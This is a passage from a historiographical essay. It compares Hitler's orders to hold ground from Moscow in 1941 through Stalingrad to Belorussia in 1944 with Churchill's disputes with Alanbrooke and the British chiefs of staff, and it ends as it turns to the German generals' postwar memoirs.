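Hitler eventually accepted much the same line that his commanders had wanted a month earlier. Parts of the army group were already on it. Guderian and Schmidt had retreated to its southern end without waiting for permission, and their east-facing fronts held there in January. In the north, the two panzer groups had withdrawn with Hitler's permission, reaching the Lama and Ruza rivers by 19 December, and had had time to dig in. General Georg-Hans Reinhardt, commander of the Third Panzer Group, opposed any further withdrawal at the end of December because so much of his equipment had frozen in place that his men would have had to leave with only their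 rifles. The order therefore mattered most in the centre and around Rzhev, where commanders wanted to move and mostly could not.

### Blumentritt and Stahel

One of the officers who later defended the order was Günther Blumentritt, a colonel who had been the Fourth Army's chief of staff that December. He wrote that Hitler had believed he could ward off catastrophe before Moscow and "did in fact succeed in doing so". He called the order "undoubtedly correct". Many later writers have agreed that it prevented a disaster like Napoleon's.

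Blumentritt's opinion carries some weight because he was there, and because German generals after the war were usually keener to blame Hitler than to praise him. The scenes on the road from Klin also make his fear of a rout believable. But his claim was counterfactual, and officers at his own headquarters had not taken that view at the time. On 8 January the Fourth Army's chief of staff was pressing Kluge to order a retreat himself if Hitler would not.

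Stahel argues that the generals saved the army by ignoring the halt order where they had to. Hitler applied one rule to hundreds of miles of front, some of it quiet and some of it collapsing, and he could review very few of the local crises. When he did allow a retreat, it was usually after days of argument, and men had already died because of the delay. Stahel relies largely on letters, private diaries and unit records from those weeks. Hoepner wrote to his wife on 17 December that the order was a "death sentence" for his panzer group, and Reinhardt asked in his diary what he was supposed to hold with.

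This is better evidence than a memoir, but it mainly shows that the generals hated the order. Showing that disobedience saved the army requires cases of units that survived because they withdrew. Lopez (2015), in *The Survival of Auftragstaktik during the Soviet Counterattack*, offers case studies in which officers at division level and below kept their independence and pulled back against the order. Wray had earlier concluded the opposite, that Hitler's demand for literal obedience and the lack of reserves drove commanders at every level to supervise their subordinates more closely. Both could have happened that winter, since an officer might well withdraw a battalion without asking and then refuse the same freedom to the captains under him.

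Disobedience also did some harm. Guderian retreated south-west, away from Kluge's old Fourth Army, and was slow to send troops to the stretch of the Oka between them. By early January the gap between the two armies had grown to fifty miles, and Soviet troops poured through it towards the Fourth Army's only good road. Guderian had probably saved his own divisions partly by putting the Fourth Army in greater danger.

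In "Retreat from Moscow" (2019), a short article about his book, David Stahel calls the winter a German strategic success. He points out that Stalin meant to destroy Army Group Center but did not eliminate a single German division, and that Hitler lost only one of the seven important towns he meant to keep, Kaluga. He puts losses over three months at 262,524 Germans and 1.6 million Soviets, a ratio of six to one.

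That ratio is too favorable to the Germans. In Bouverie's figures in Air Mail, the German number covers only Army Group Center, while the Soviet number covers the whole Red Army, which was also fighting around Leningrad and in the south. A division could also remain on the list after it had stopped being useful. Wray writes of the complete destruction of German infantry divisions in December, and one regiment near Staritsa was down to 200 men by the 28th. Still, even after a generous correction, the Soviets lost far more men than the Germans, and they retook only about 7 per cent of the territory Germany had conquered. HistoryNet's review of the book concludes that the Soviets were victorious but not triumphant, which seems about right.

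Soviet mistakes contributed a good deal to the German army's survival. Many of the attackers were half-trained, and some had no rifles. On 9 December Zhukov's headquarters complained that units were pushing the Germans back head-on instead of going round them. He asked for four fresh armies to reinforce his advance, but Stalin and the Stavka sent the reinforcements to the outer flanks, hoping for a huge encirclement, and in January they widened the offensive to most of the front. A reviewer in Weapons and Warfare regrets that Stahel used relatively few Soviet sources. Those sources matter here because judging whether a retreating German army would have escaped requires knowing how fast the Russians could have followed it.

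Stahel is more convincing about the order as Hitler meant it, since an army that obeyed it to the letter would probably have lost several corps. Blumentritt has a point about the few days around 18 December, when the centre had no prepared line behind it and a general retreat might have got out of control. Bock could not choose between the two dangers, so it is hard to call Hitler reckless for choosing one. He overreached by keeping the decision to himself for the next four weeks, down to the movements of single corps that he could not see.

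Hitler drew the simpler lesson that he had saved the army group. His generals had predicted its destruction, he had told them to hold, and it was still there in the spring. He told his circle that Brauchitsch had spoiled the whole campaign in the east by interfering and disobeying. Stahel notes that the order influenced Hitler's thinking for the rest of the war. Hitler had also filled some of the vacant commands with men he expected to be loyal, including Friedrich Paulus, a staff officer who took over the Sixth Army that winter and was still commanding it at Stalingrad.

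## Stalingrad and the later orders to hold, 1942–44

By the summer of 1942 Germany was too weak to attack along the whole Eastern Front again, so Hitler attacked only in the south, where he wanted the oilfields of the Caucasus. *Too Little Too Late*, an article on the campaign, says it would be hard to exaggerate how much that oil seemed to matter to the German war economy. Paulus testified at Nuremberg that Hitler had told the army group's senior officers on 1 June that he would have to end the war if he did not get the oil of Maykop and Grozny.

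The original plan was for the army to reach the Volga at Stalingrad first, to protect its northern flank, and then turn south for the oil. On 23 July Hitler issued Directive 45, which ordered both at once. Army Group A was to take the Caucasus while Army Group B, which included Paulus's Sixth Army, took Stalingrad. Hitler wrote in the directive that only weak enemy forces had escaped across the Don, though he also expected the Soviets to defend Stalingrad stubbornly. He was so confident that he planned to send one of his best divisions to western Europe and five more from the Crimea to Leningrad.

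In their chapter *Hitler's Grand Design*, Ziemke and Bauer call splitting the army this way a "cardinal tactical sin". The two army groups had to share one usable railway and the trucks that ran from its last station, and within days Sixth Army's tanks had stopped for lack of fuel. The historian Robert Citino tells Laurence Rees in *Hitler and Operation Blue* that the decision made no sense even at the time, and that Halder argued against it.

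Halder had already protested on 17 July, when Hitler sent most of his armour towards Rostov to trap the retreating Russians. Halder said this would only produce a useless pile-up of tanks. By 25 July twenty divisions stood within fifty miles of the city, most of them with nothing useful to do. Halder's advice was better that summer than in 1941.

The advance into the Caucasus slowed in August. In September Hitler dismissed Field Marshal Wilhelm List, the commander of Army Group A, and commanded the army group himself until late November. Jodl defended List and fell out of favour too. On 24 September Hitler dismissed Halder, telling him that the General Staff needed educating in "fanatical faith". The new chief of staff, General Kurt Zeitzler, came from a quiet post in western Europe, and Hitler probably expected him to be easier to manage.

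### The encirclement

By October German guns could reach all of the river bank that the Soviets still held at Stalingrad, and Soviet ships could no longer use the Volga as a through route, so the army had done what the plan required. But Hitler had promised the German public that nobody would drive the army out of the city, and he ordered Paulus to take the rest of it. On 6 November he even chose from a map which of the ruined factory districts Paulus should attack first. This was overreach by almost any definition, and Zeitzler and the chiefs of staff of both Sixth Army and Army Group B thought his sequence would use up too many men.

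Romanian armies with few effective anti-tank guns held much of the front on either side of the city. In late September several Romanian divisions had panicked under a half-hearted attack. General Hermann Hoth, whose Fourth Panzer Army stood south of Stalingrad, had warned that even moderate shelling would make them fall back. The Soviet counter-offensive that Zhukov and Vasilevsky had prepared broke through the Romanians north-west of the city on 19 November and south of it on the 20th. The two Soviet forces met behind Sixth Army on the 23rd.

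Hitler was on holiday in Bavaria on 21 November when he told Paulus to stand fast "regardless of the danger of a temporary encirclement", according to Ziemke and Bauer in *Thrust And Counterthrust*. In October he had made rigid defence the rule for the coming winter, because he believed his halt order had saved the army before Moscow.

Paulus radioed on the 22nd that he meant to hold if he could close a gap on his southern side and receive enough supplies by air. If he could not, he wanted freedom to give up the city and break out to the south-west. He asked again on the evening of the 23rd, much more urgently, and added that all five of his corps commanders agreed. General Maximilian von Weichs, who commanded Army Group B, supported the request. Hitler spent that day travelling to East Prussia, and told Zeitzler by telephone to decide nothing. Early on the 24th he ordered Sixth Army to stay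 where it was and promised to supply it by air.

During the night of the 23rd one corps commander, General Walther von Seydlitz, began pulling back divisions at the north-eastern corner of the pocket without waiting for permission, hoping to force a breakout. Hitler suspected Paulus of ordering the withdrawal and made Seydlitz personally responsible for holding the northern front.

### Göring and the airlift

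Hayward (1997), in *Stalingrad*, used the diaries of the air force commanders to show that Hitler was considering an airlift before Hermann Göring, the head of the German air force, made the rash promise he is usually said to have believed. On 20 November Hitler asked Göring's chief of staff, Hans Jeschonnek, whether aircraft could supply Sixth Army until a relief force arrived. Jeschonnek expected the army to be cut off only briefly, and said they could if they had enough aircraft and good airfields. He pointed out that the air force had supplied 100,000 men surrounded at Demyansk, south of Leningrad, the winter before.

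The Demyansk airlift was a poor precedent for supplying Stalingrad by air. The roughly 100,000 troops at Demyansk had needed 300 tons of supplies a day, and the Luftwaffe had committed almost 500 transport aircraft to the job because winter kept most of them on the ground. About 250,000 men were trapped at Stalingrad, so they would have needed 750 tons a day at the same ration. The Soviet air force had barely interfered with the Demyansk airlift, but it was much stronger around Stalingrad.

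The air force officers responsible for the airlift said at once that supplying Sixth Army by air was impossible. General Martin Fiebig, who commanded the air corps at Stalingrad, telephoned the army's chief of staff, Arthur Schmidt, on the 21st and again the next morning to warn him. Fiebig's superior, General Wolfram von Richthofen, spent the night of the 21st telephoning Göring, Zeitzler, Jeschonnek and Weichs. General Wolfgang Pickert, the senior air force officer trapped with Sixth Army, told Paulus and Schmidt in person to break out. Schmidt replied that they lacked the fuel to do so, would have to leave 15,000 sick and wounded behind, and would probably suffer a "Napoleonic" catastrophe. He said that supplying the army by air "simply has to be done."

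Hitler admired Richthofen, but nobody would put Richthofen's calls through to him. Hitler heard these objections only second-hand from Zeitzler, whom he considered a pessimist. Jeschonnek soon changed his mind and told Hitler so, but by then Göring had given his own assurance. Jeschonnek also discovered that the standard supply containers held only about two-thirds of what he had assumed. Göring forbade him to tell Hitler, then left for Paris and spent four days visiting art dealers.

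Hayward thinks Göring knew the promise was false. His best evidence is that Göring told a friend, Bruno Lörzer, that Hitler had left him no choice but to agree. Lörzer repeated this in 1956, so it may be an excuse Göring made after the event. Hitler admitted to Richthofen in February 1943 that he had promised the airlift without Göring's knowledge.

In the best-known scene of the affair, Zeitzler tells Göring to his face that his promise is a lie. Hayward dates this quarrel to about the 27th, after the airlift had started. Most writers put it just before Hitler's order of the 24th, but Göring was in Paris then. By his own account, Zeitzler had argued with Hitler on the night of the 23rd, but Göring was probably not in the room.

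| Tons per day | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Sixth Army's first estimate of its needs | 750 | Hayward |
| Its reduced estimate, a few days later | 500 | Hayward |
| Zeitzler's bare minimum, averaged over all days | 300 | Hayward |
| Göring's promise | 600 | Ziemke and Bauer |
| Average delivered, 1–23 December | 90 | Ziemke and Bauer |
| Average delivered, first three weeks of January | 120 | Ziemke and Bauer |

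Osprey Publishing's *The Luftwaffe's Stalingrad Airlift* counts 4,487 flights and just over 8,300 metric tons delivered during the 71-day airlift, or 117 tons a day. For 250,000 men, that was less than half a kilogram each a day, including fuel and ammunition. Deliveries reached 300 tons on only one day in the first three weeks of December. The weather was often clear at the air bases but foggy over the pocket, and the air force had recently sent 400 combat aircraft from the Eastern Front to North Africa.

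### What the generals advised

Hitler overrode Paulus, the five corps commanders, Weichs, Zeitzler and Richthofen. Seydlitz made the case for a breakout most bluntly in his *Evaluation of the Situation of Sixth Army in the Stalingrad Pocket*, dated 25 November. He wrote that the army must break out or face destruction within a few days. He weakened his argument by claiming that even a thousand tons of supplies a day would not be enough, when the army's quartermaster had just asked for 500. Paulus told him to mind his own business but agreed with his conclusion.

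Other advisers supported Hitler. Wilhelm Keitel, the head of the armed forces high command, kept telling him to hold the Volga. Jodl thought the army should not give up so much captured ground before a relief attack had been tried. The most important of them was Field Marshal Erich von Manstein, whom Hitler considered his best field commander and had just put in charge of a new Army Group Don to restore the front. On 24 November Manstein reported that a breakout was the safest course and that staying would be extremely dangerous. But he could not agree "at present" that the army had to break out at once, because he thought a relief attack could start in early December if the promised reinforcements came.

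Manstein's report made Hitler's decision harder to reverse. It did not cause the decision, because Manstein sent it some hours after Hitler had given his order. Hitler told Zeitzler that Manstein's view was much closer to his own than those of his "defeatist" generals. Ziemke and Bauer doubt that Hitler would have given way even if Manstein, Weichs and Paulus had all agreed. In his memoirs, Manstein blamed Göring for the airlift.

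In his own first message, Paulus had also allowed for staying if supplies arrived, so the most important question that week was how many tons could be flown in. Hitler could have settled it in one conversation with Richthofen. Instead, he had accepted figures from a man who had not checked them and then from Göring, who did not know them.

### The relief attempt and the breakout order

Manstein planned to attack towards the pocket with two panzer corps. Soviet attacks tied one of them down, so on 12 December he attacked with the other, which had two divisions. Hitler held back a third division until the next day because he was worried about the front further north. On the 19th the relief force reached the Mishkova river, thirty-five miles from the pocket, and could get no further. Hitler had heard that Sixth Army had only enough fuel to go eighteen miles.

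That day Manstein asked Hitler to let the army break out and give up Stalingrad in stages. Hitler refused. A week earlier he had told Zeitzler that if they left the city they would never retake it and would "sacrifice the whole sense of this campaign". He wanted the relief force to open a corridor so that Paulus could stay.

Meanwhile Soviet armies had broken through the Italians on the Don and were driving towards the airfields that supplied the pocket. On the afternoon of 23 December Manstein asked Paulus by teleprinter whether he could still break out if there was no other choice. Paulus said it would be better to do it immediately than later, and asked, "Do you empower me to begin the preparations?" Manstein answered that he could not give that authority that day and hoped for a decision the next. Paulus wanted six days, 300,000 gallons of fuel and 500 tons of rations. Hitler replied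 to Manstein with a list of questions, including whether the Russians might soon run out of supplies. Three days later Paulus reported that his men were too weak to break out unless someone first opened a supply route to them.

Ziemke and Bauer write in *Stalingrad, Finale* that Manstein and Paulus had both "sidestepped the responsibility" for a breakout that neither could legally order without Hitler's approval. The criticism is fair to both, though Manstein outranked Paulus, knew more about the front outside the encirclement and had better access to Hitler. Paulus commanded the troops, but he could not know whether the relief force would still be there when he reached it. On 21 December, Paulus's chief of staff was still calling evacuation an act of desperation and said the army could hold out indefinitely if aircraft brought enough supplies and replacements.

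The previous winter, Guderian and Hoepner had withdrawn troops without permission and were dismissed for it. Disobedience was harder for Paulus. A general could withdraw a corps in an afternoon, but an army breaking out of an encirclement would have to destroy most of its equipment and abandon positions it could not return to.

### The surrender

The Soviets began their final attack on 10 January. On the 22nd Paulus radioed that he had more than 12,000 wounded men without care, and asked what orders he should give to troops with no ammunition. Hitler answered, "Surrender is out of the question." On the 28th Sixth Army stopped feeding its wounded. Hitler promoted Paulus to field marshal two days later, expecting him to kill himself. Paulus surrendered on the morning of the 31st, and the last 33,000 men, in the north of the city, surrendered on 2 February.

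Ziemke and Bauer put German losses in the pocket at somewhat over 200,000, and doubt that anyone ever established the exact number. Aircraft had flown out 30,000 wounded. Soviet accounts give 147,000 German dead and 91,000 prisoners. Hayward counts 108,000 prisoners, of whom 91,000 surrendered in the last three days, and says only 6,000 returned to Germany.

Hitler often said afterwards, with some justification, that Sixth Army had tied down Soviet troops at a critical time. In late November the Soviets had 94 divisions and brigades around the pocket and only 49 facing the weak German and Romanian forces outside it, while Army Group A was still deep in the Caucasus and depended on the railway through Rostov. But Hitler was slow to use the time this gained. He did not order Army Group A to begin pulling back until 28 December, and Ziemke notes in *Stalingrad, the Turning Point* that Hitler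 then seemed to welcome delays.

### Withdrawals that Hitler approved

Hitler sometimes allowed retreats. In February 1943 he agreed to give up Demyansk and the much larger bulge around Rzhev, which his troops had defended at great cost for over a year. The Ninth Army left Rzhev in March in good order. The withdrawal shortened the German front by roughly 200 miles and released about twenty divisions. That February Hitler also let Manstein pull back in the south, and Manstein used the panzer divisions he gained to counter-attack and retake Kharkov. Zeitzler and the field commanders had to argue for weeks to get such decisions, but they sometimes succeeded when they showed Hitler what he would gain.

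When Hitler refused to allow a retreat, he often gave economic or political reasons. He wanted to keep the coal of the Donets Basin and the manganese mines at Nikopol, which supplied German steelmakers. He held on to the Crimea in the winter of 1943–44, after the Red Army had cut it off by land, because he thought losing it would encourage Turkey to side with the Allies and still feared for the Romanian oilfields. Generals were poorly placed to judge such matters, and Clausewitz would have left them to the political leader.

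Hitler's reasons for holding ground were not always good. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, recalled that he told Zeitzler in November 1943 that Germany had enough manganese for about a year without Nikopol, and that Hitler was furious with him for saying so. Hitler had a better case on Turkey. It stopped selling chrome to Germany in April 1944, while the Red Army was retaking the Crimea, although Allied pressure probably mattered more.

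### The fortified places

On 8 March 1944 Hitler made holding ground systematic by ordering commanders to treat selected towns on the Eastern Front as "fortified places", which would serve the same purpose as the fortresses of the past. Their garrisons were to let themselves be surrounded, then tie down as many Soviet troops as possible to prepare the way for a counter-attack. Each town's commandant could give it up only if the army group commander ordered it with Hitler's approval.

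The idea depended on having a relief force. At Kovel, in north-western Ukraine, German tanks broke through to the garrison in early April after about three weeks. At Tarnopol, further south, relief did not arrive in time, and only a few dozen of some 4,600 defenders escaped.

Army Group Center had several fortified places in Belorussia, including Vitebsk, Mogilev and Bobruisk. In May its commander, Field Marshal Ernst Busch, suggested withdrawing to a shorter line. Hitler rebuked him, and Busch enforced the orders to hold afterwards. Before the battle, General Hans Jordan of the Ninth Army objected that a rigid defence would prevent him from stopping the attack he expected.

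The main Soviet offensive began on 22–23 June. At Vitebsk, Hitler eventually let most of a surrounded corps withdraw but insisted that one of its four divisions stay behind. The Soviets destroyed almost the whole corps within days. They took Minsk on 3 July and reached the Vistula, in Poland, by the end of the month. The Germans lost more than twenty-five divisions. Estimates of their casualties vary from about 300,000 to 400,000 men, partly because historians end the count on different dates.

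The fortified places made this defeat worse by tying down divisions in towns that Soviet tanks could drive around, but they were not its only cause. The Soviets had more than three times as many soldiers in the area and a far greater advantage in tanks. German army intelligence had also expected the main attack further south, in Ukraine, and the high command had moved most of Army Group Center's armour there. Hitler and his professional advisers had both made this mistake. Hitler dismissed Jordan and then Busch before the end of June, although Busch had followed his orders.

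## Churchill and Alanbrooke, 1941–45

Churchill argued with his service chiefs for most of the Second World War, above all with General Alan Brooke, who became head of the army in December 1941. Brooke also chaired the Chiefs of Staff Committee from March 1942 until after the war, when he became Lord Alanbrooke. Hitler had four chiefs of the army general staff in the same period.

### The Chiefs of Staff Committee

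From late 1943 the Chiefs of Staff Committee consisted of Brooke, Air Marshal Sir Charles Portal, Admiral Sir Andrew Cunningham and General Ismay. According to Ehrman's *Grand Strategy, Volume VI* (1956), part of the British official history, the committee met 573 times in 1942, about eleven times a week. Churchill seldom took the chair. He dealt with the chiefs mostly through written minutes and separate conferences. As he and the chiefs settled more between them, the ministers' Defence Committee became less important, and its operations side met 14 times in 1943, down from 76 in 1941.

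Ismay, who had headed Churchill's small staff since May 1940, also ran the military side of the War Cabinet secretariat. He carried Churchill's demands to the chiefs and brought back their objections, and both sides trusted him.

A dispute usually began with a minute in which Churchill asked for an operation or challenged a figure. The chiefs passed it to the Joint Planning Staff, whose officers worked out how many troops, ships and aircraft the idea would need. The chiefs then sent Churchill their answer. If he disliked it, he called them to a meeting, often late at night, and a written directive or telegram recorded what they decided. Since July 1940 he had insisted that his orders counted only if they were in writing.

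### France, an exercise and Norway

Churchill and Brooke had their first serious argument by telephone on 14 June 1940. The French army was collapsing, and Brooke, who commanded the British troops still in western France, wanted to bring them home. Churchill told Brooke that he was there to make the French feel that Britain supported them. Brooke replied that it was impossible to make a corpse feel. Churchill eventually agreed with him, after almost half an hour by Brooke's later account and ten minutes by Churchill's memoirs. Three days later France asked for an armistice. Ships brought more than 140,000 British troops out of the western ports that month. Churchill had a political reason for keeping the troops in France, but it depended on the French still having an army to encourage, and Brooke could see that they no longer had one.

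Churchill and Brooke next argued in writing, over an exercise that Brooke, who by then commanded the army in Britain, ran in January 1941. In the exercise, five German divisions landed in Norfolk and were all in action within 48 hours. Churchill asked how many ships had carried them, how many men had drowned or died on the beaches, and who had controlled the air. He then asked the same officers to plan a British landing in France on the same assumptions. Brooke sent him figures, and Churchill found new problems with them. For example, they credited German fighters with 1,500 sorties over two days and British fighters, which had less far to fly, with 432. The exchange lasted until mid-May. Cohen (2016), in *Military Commanders Part 2*, points out that Brooke did not back down and was still promoted.

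Churchill also wanted to go back to Norway, despite the failure there in 1940. In October 1941 he told Brooke to plan an attack on Trondheim. Brooke reported that British fighters could not cover the landing, and by Brooke's account Churchill complained that he had asked for a plan and received a "masterly treatise on all the difficulties". In 1942 Churchill proposed seizing airfields in the far north instead, because German aircraft flew from them to attack the convoys to the Soviet Union. The British planners advised against it. He gave the problem to a Canadian general, Andrew McNaughton, who also found it extremely hazardous. Churchill raised it again at the Quebec conference in August 1943, as an alternative if the Allies could not land in France. The expedition never sailed, but the staffs had to keep studying it for nearly two years.

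### Rhodes, Cos and Leros

In the summer of 1943 Italy was close to surrender, and its troops held Rhodes and the other Dodecanese islands off the Turkish coast. Churchill wanted to take the islands, hoping this would help bring Turkey into the war. He called it "a business of great consequence to be thrust forward by every means". The chiefs agreed that the prize was worth the risk, according to Ehrman's *Grand Strategy, Volume V* (1956). But by the end of August the British and American chiefs had ordered the Middle East's landing ships to the Indian Ocean, and its only fully equipped division was leaving for the central Mediterranean. The local commanders reported that they could now manage only small raids or an unopposed landing.

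They tried anyway when Italy surrendered on 8 September, with the chiefs' approval. The Germans overpowered the Italians on Rhodes on the 12th. The next day Churchill telegraphed the theatre commander, General Sir Henry Maitland Wilson, that this was a time to think of Clive, the conqueror of Bengal. Small British forces landed on Cos, which had an airfield, and on Leros and several other islands. The Germans captured Cos on 3–4 October.

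Churchill then asked President Franklin Roosevelt for enough landing craft and troops to take Rhodes. Roosevelt refused, and refused again when Churchill offered to fly out and settle it at General Dwight Eisenhower's headquarters. Brooke wrote in his diary on 8 October that he could no longer control Churchill, who had worked himself into a frenzy over the island. The next day the British and American commanders in the Mediterranean unanimously advised against the attack, because the Germans had decided to stand and fight south of Rome. Churchill gave way over Rhodes but urged Wilson to cling on to Leros. German troops landed there on 12 November and took the island in four days, capturing about 3,200 British troops.

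The chiefs had approved the first landings, so Churchill did not override them. The landings were a gamble that risked little and might have worked if the Italians on Rhodes had held out. The worse mistake was to stay on Leros after the loss of Cos had left it without nearby fighters, and Churchill's enthusiasm made it harder for anyone to recommend leaving. Roosevelt's refusal did more than the chiefs' objections to stop the operation from growing.

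### Sumatra or the Pacific

The longest quarrel was about how to fight Japan. The chiefs wanted to send the fleet to fight beside the Americans in the Pacific, and to send several divisions after it once Germany was defeated. Churchill wanted to keep the main British effort in the Indian Ocean and land in northern Sumatra, as a step towards recapturing Singapore. He and Anthony Eden, the Foreign Secretary, feared that if the Americans won the war in the Pacific, they would expect to decide the future of Malaya.

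The Defence Committee discussed the question on 19 January 1944 but could not agree. Much of the argument was about how many troops an attack needed. Churchill was already angry that Admiral Lord Louis Mountbatten, the Allied commander in South-East Asia, had wanted 50,000 men to attack 5,000 Japanese on the Andaman Islands. He said the Americans managed with two and a half to one. Mountbatten replied that they had used six to one at Guadalcanal, more than four to one in the Gilbert Islands and nearly seven to one at Munda. On 23 February the planners reported that Britain could not invade Sumatra in 1944, and could do so in March 1945 only if Germany was beaten by October 1944.

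The next day London learned that the main Japanese fleet was moving to Singapore. Churchill thought this made it dangerous to send the best British ships to the Pacific. The chiefs thought land-based aircraft and a small fleet could protect the Indian Ocean. The Japanese ships left in September without attacking anything there.

Churchill set out his case in a memorandum dated 29 February, and the chiefs answered it point by point. They began by rewriting his description of their plan, because he had left out its main purpose, to get within reach of Japan as early as possible. On 4 March Ismay warned Churchill that the chiefs might resign, and that a breach so close to the invasion of France would be "little short of catastrophic". He suggested that Churchill decide the question on political grounds, so that the chiefs could obey without having to say they had changed their military opinion.

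When the two sides met on 8 March, they found that neither knew enough about shipping. The Minister of War Transport and the First Sea Lord had produced different figures and not compared them. Roosevelt then told Churchill that the Americans would probably not need British ships in the Pacific before the summer of 1945, which weakened the British chiefs' case. But the American chiefs of staff would not support a landing in Sumatra either.

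According to the Churchill Archives Centre catalogue (1944), Churchill prepared a minute on 19 March telling the chiefs that he felt it his duty to give certain rulings. One was that the Bay of Bengal would remain the centre of the British war against Japan. Two days later Brooke wrote in his diary that it would be better for all three chiefs to resign than to accept it. They did not resign, and Churchill did not enforce the ruling. He spent the next few weeks going through the Sumatra plan with the planners, who reported that by mid-April he had accepted that the forces could not be found.

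Both sides then considered an advance from Australia towards Borneo. The chiefs had arrived at this plan by cutting down their Pacific plan, and Churchill by looking for a substitute for Sumatra. In May, however, Churchill told John Curtin, the Australian prime minister, that it was no compromise "but was a new project altogether", according to the minutes of the staff conference. In August Churchill and the chiefs dropped this plan too. They agreed to prepare an attack on Rangoon and to offer the Americans the fleet, which fought near Okinawa the following spring.

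RUSI's *Alanbrooke, Churchill's Right-Hand General* credits Brooke with talking Churchill out of the operation in Indonesia. Brooke did resist it, but the shortage of ships and men probably did as much to persuade Churchill once he had gone through the figures himself.

### Did Churchill ever overrule the chiefs?

In a review published by the International Churchill Society (2009), Andrew Roberts writes that Churchill "never once overruled" the Chiefs of Staff Committee. Harmon (2001), who taught at the US Marine Corps staff college, makes the narrower claim that Churchill would not overrule the chiefs when they agreed. Ehrman says only that Churchill would not act on a purely military matter without their consent.

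Ehrman's version fits the evidence best, mainly because of the word "purely". In July 1944 the chiefs gave Churchill two options for occupying Greece when the Germans left, one with 80,000 troops and one with 10,000. They favoured the larger force, but Churchill and the Foreign Office preferred the smaller one, and the War Cabinet approved it. Their aim of stopping a Communist-led resistance movement from seizing power was political, but the number of soldiers needed was at least partly a military question. The chiefs were probably right, because fighting broke out in Athens in December and Britain had to send large reinforcements. Churchill also wanted to land on 11 September whether or not the Germans had gone, but the chiefs insisted on waiting and got their way.

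On its face, Churchill's ruling of March 1944 also overrode the Chiefs of Staff, though he never carried it out. In 1941 he had overruled only one of the chiefs, General Sir John Dill, Brooke's predecessor, when he sent a convoy of tanks to Egypt that Dill thought Britain might need against an invasion. All but one of the ships arrived, with about 250 tanks.

Counting formal overrulings also misses the times when the chiefs gave in. In October 1941 the Admiralty opposed sending the new battleship *Prince of Wales* to the Far East. Churchill and Eden pressed for it in the Defence Committee, and Admiral Pound agreed to let her sail as far as Cape Town. She went on to Singapore, and Japanese aircraft sank her on 10 December. Ehrman concedes that Churchill's pressure on the chiefs could "often prove irresistible".

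### Brooke's diaries

Brooke kept a diary for his wife throughout the war, usually writing late at night. The historian Arthur Bryant published edited parts of it in 1957 and 1959, and Alex Danchev and Daniel Todman published the whole text in 2001. Howard (2001), in *Chained to the chariot of a gifted lunatic*, says Brooke agreed to the first publication partly because he was short of money and partly because Churchill's memoirs had left the chiefs of staff almost entirely out of the story. Howard calls it "a wild overstatement" to describe Bryant's edition as heavily censored, and thinks the full text adds nothing new about the conduct of the war.

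Bryant held back some of the harshest passages. Cohen (2014) quotes one from 10 September 1944, in which Brooke called Churchill a "public menace" and wrote that Britain would have been lost without him, but "with him England has been on the verge of disaster time and again".

Brooke's diary is good evidence of how he felt and when, but much weaker evidence that Churchill was wrong. Harmon calls it a "steam vent". He notes that Brooke was just as rude about the strategic abilities of Marshall, Eisenhower, Alexander and Mountbatten, and wrote little about the many things he and Churchill agreed on, such as beating Germany first and fighting in the Mediterranean. Brooke could also be unfair about Churchill's reasons. After the war, he claimed that the only reason Churchill ever gave for returning to Norway was that Hitler had begun unrolling the map of Europe there, so Churchill would start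 rolling it up from there. But in 1942 Churchill had argued for the plan as a way to protect the Arctic convoys.

*Breakdown and Resolution (1943)*, by yubik, quotes the entry for 19 January 1944, which has the same weakness. Brooke recorded four hours of meetings in which "we settled nothing", and blamed Churchill for living from hand to mouth. The Defence Committee first split over Japan that day. Churchill's ministers supported him, and they had a reasonable political objection to the chiefs' plan, though this isn't apparent from the diary. Churchill had also just returned from Morocco, where he had been recovering from pneumonia. UC Press, which published the American edition, describes Brooke's despair as particularly acute that winter.

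A reviewer in The Spectator (1957) praised Brooke's story for running on "without long documents to hold it up", but those documents contain Churchill's side of the argument. Brooke himself sometimes balanced his criticism with praise. In August 1943, after a page of complaints, he added that Churchill had "superhuman genius".

### What the arguments achieved, and what they cost

Churchill's questions did catch mistakes. In spring 1944 he rejected a naval plan to build the post-war fleet around battleships, more than two years after aircraft had sunk the *Prince of Wales*. That September the Joint Intelligence Committee predicted that Germany would collapse by December, and he rightly disagreed. Cohen gives both examples and argues that British strategy improved whether Churchill or his advisers had to change their minds.

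This worked only because the people answering knew as much as Churchill did and were willing to say so. Dill knew his subject, but Churchill's insults to the army hurt him. Ismay thought Dill should have laughed them off, and said Churchill preferred someone who would stand up to him. Churchill replaced Dill with Alanbrooke, who had already refused him over France and Trondheim, and kept him for the rest of the war. By 1944 Churchill may not have had much choice, since the three chiefs of staff nearly always presented a united front and he could hardly lose them all just before the invasion of France. Halder had no such leverage over Hitler when he suggested in August 1941 that he and Brauchitsch resign.

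Putting everything on paper also helped, because the chiefs could show Churchill exactly where he had misdescribed their plan, and Ismay could see that the dispute over Japan was partly political and suggest a way out.

Churchill took up much of the chiefs' time and energy. According to the Washington Examiner's *War Is Too Important to Be Left to the Generals*, he kept them up late even though they had to get up early. They were overworked even without him. Ehrman found that they rarely had time to discuss strategy as such, and prints an agenda from March 1945 that lists the classification of Swedish weather reports two places above the German will to resist.

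Close questioning could also make the figures worse. Mountbatten's staff knew that Churchill would attack any large demand for troops, so they tended to produce low estimates for Sumatra. Churchill then used the low estimates to attack the higher ones. Three separate calculations appeared within three days in mid-February 1944.

The argument about Japan lasted more than six months, and Curtin waited nearly three months to hear what had happened to the plan agreed at Cairo in December 1943. Ehrman, who greatly admires Churchill, cites the argument as a case in which Churchill's genius "could turn sour". Britain could tolerate the delay because the Americans were doing most of the fighting in the Pacific and did not yet need the British fleet. Ismay told Churchill in March that ministers and chiefs agreed completely about Europe. A quarrel of the same length over Normandy would have been far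 more dangerous.

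## The German generals' memoirs and how historians corrected them

After Hitler killed himself on 30 April 1945, the generals he had overruled began to explain the defeat. For the next two decades, most Western readers learned about the Eastern Front from them. They described a skilled and honourable army that had lost because Hitler, an amateur, kept interfering with it.

Some of them agreed on this line very early. In July 1945 American microphones recorded Field Marshal Wilhelm von Leeb, who had led the attack on Leningrad, advising Guderian and another general on how to answer a questionnaire. He told them to stress that the German officer "has done nothing but his duty in this war". The three also wanted to persuade the Americans that Hitler was a madman who alone had caused the catastrophe.

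### Halder and the US Army's historians

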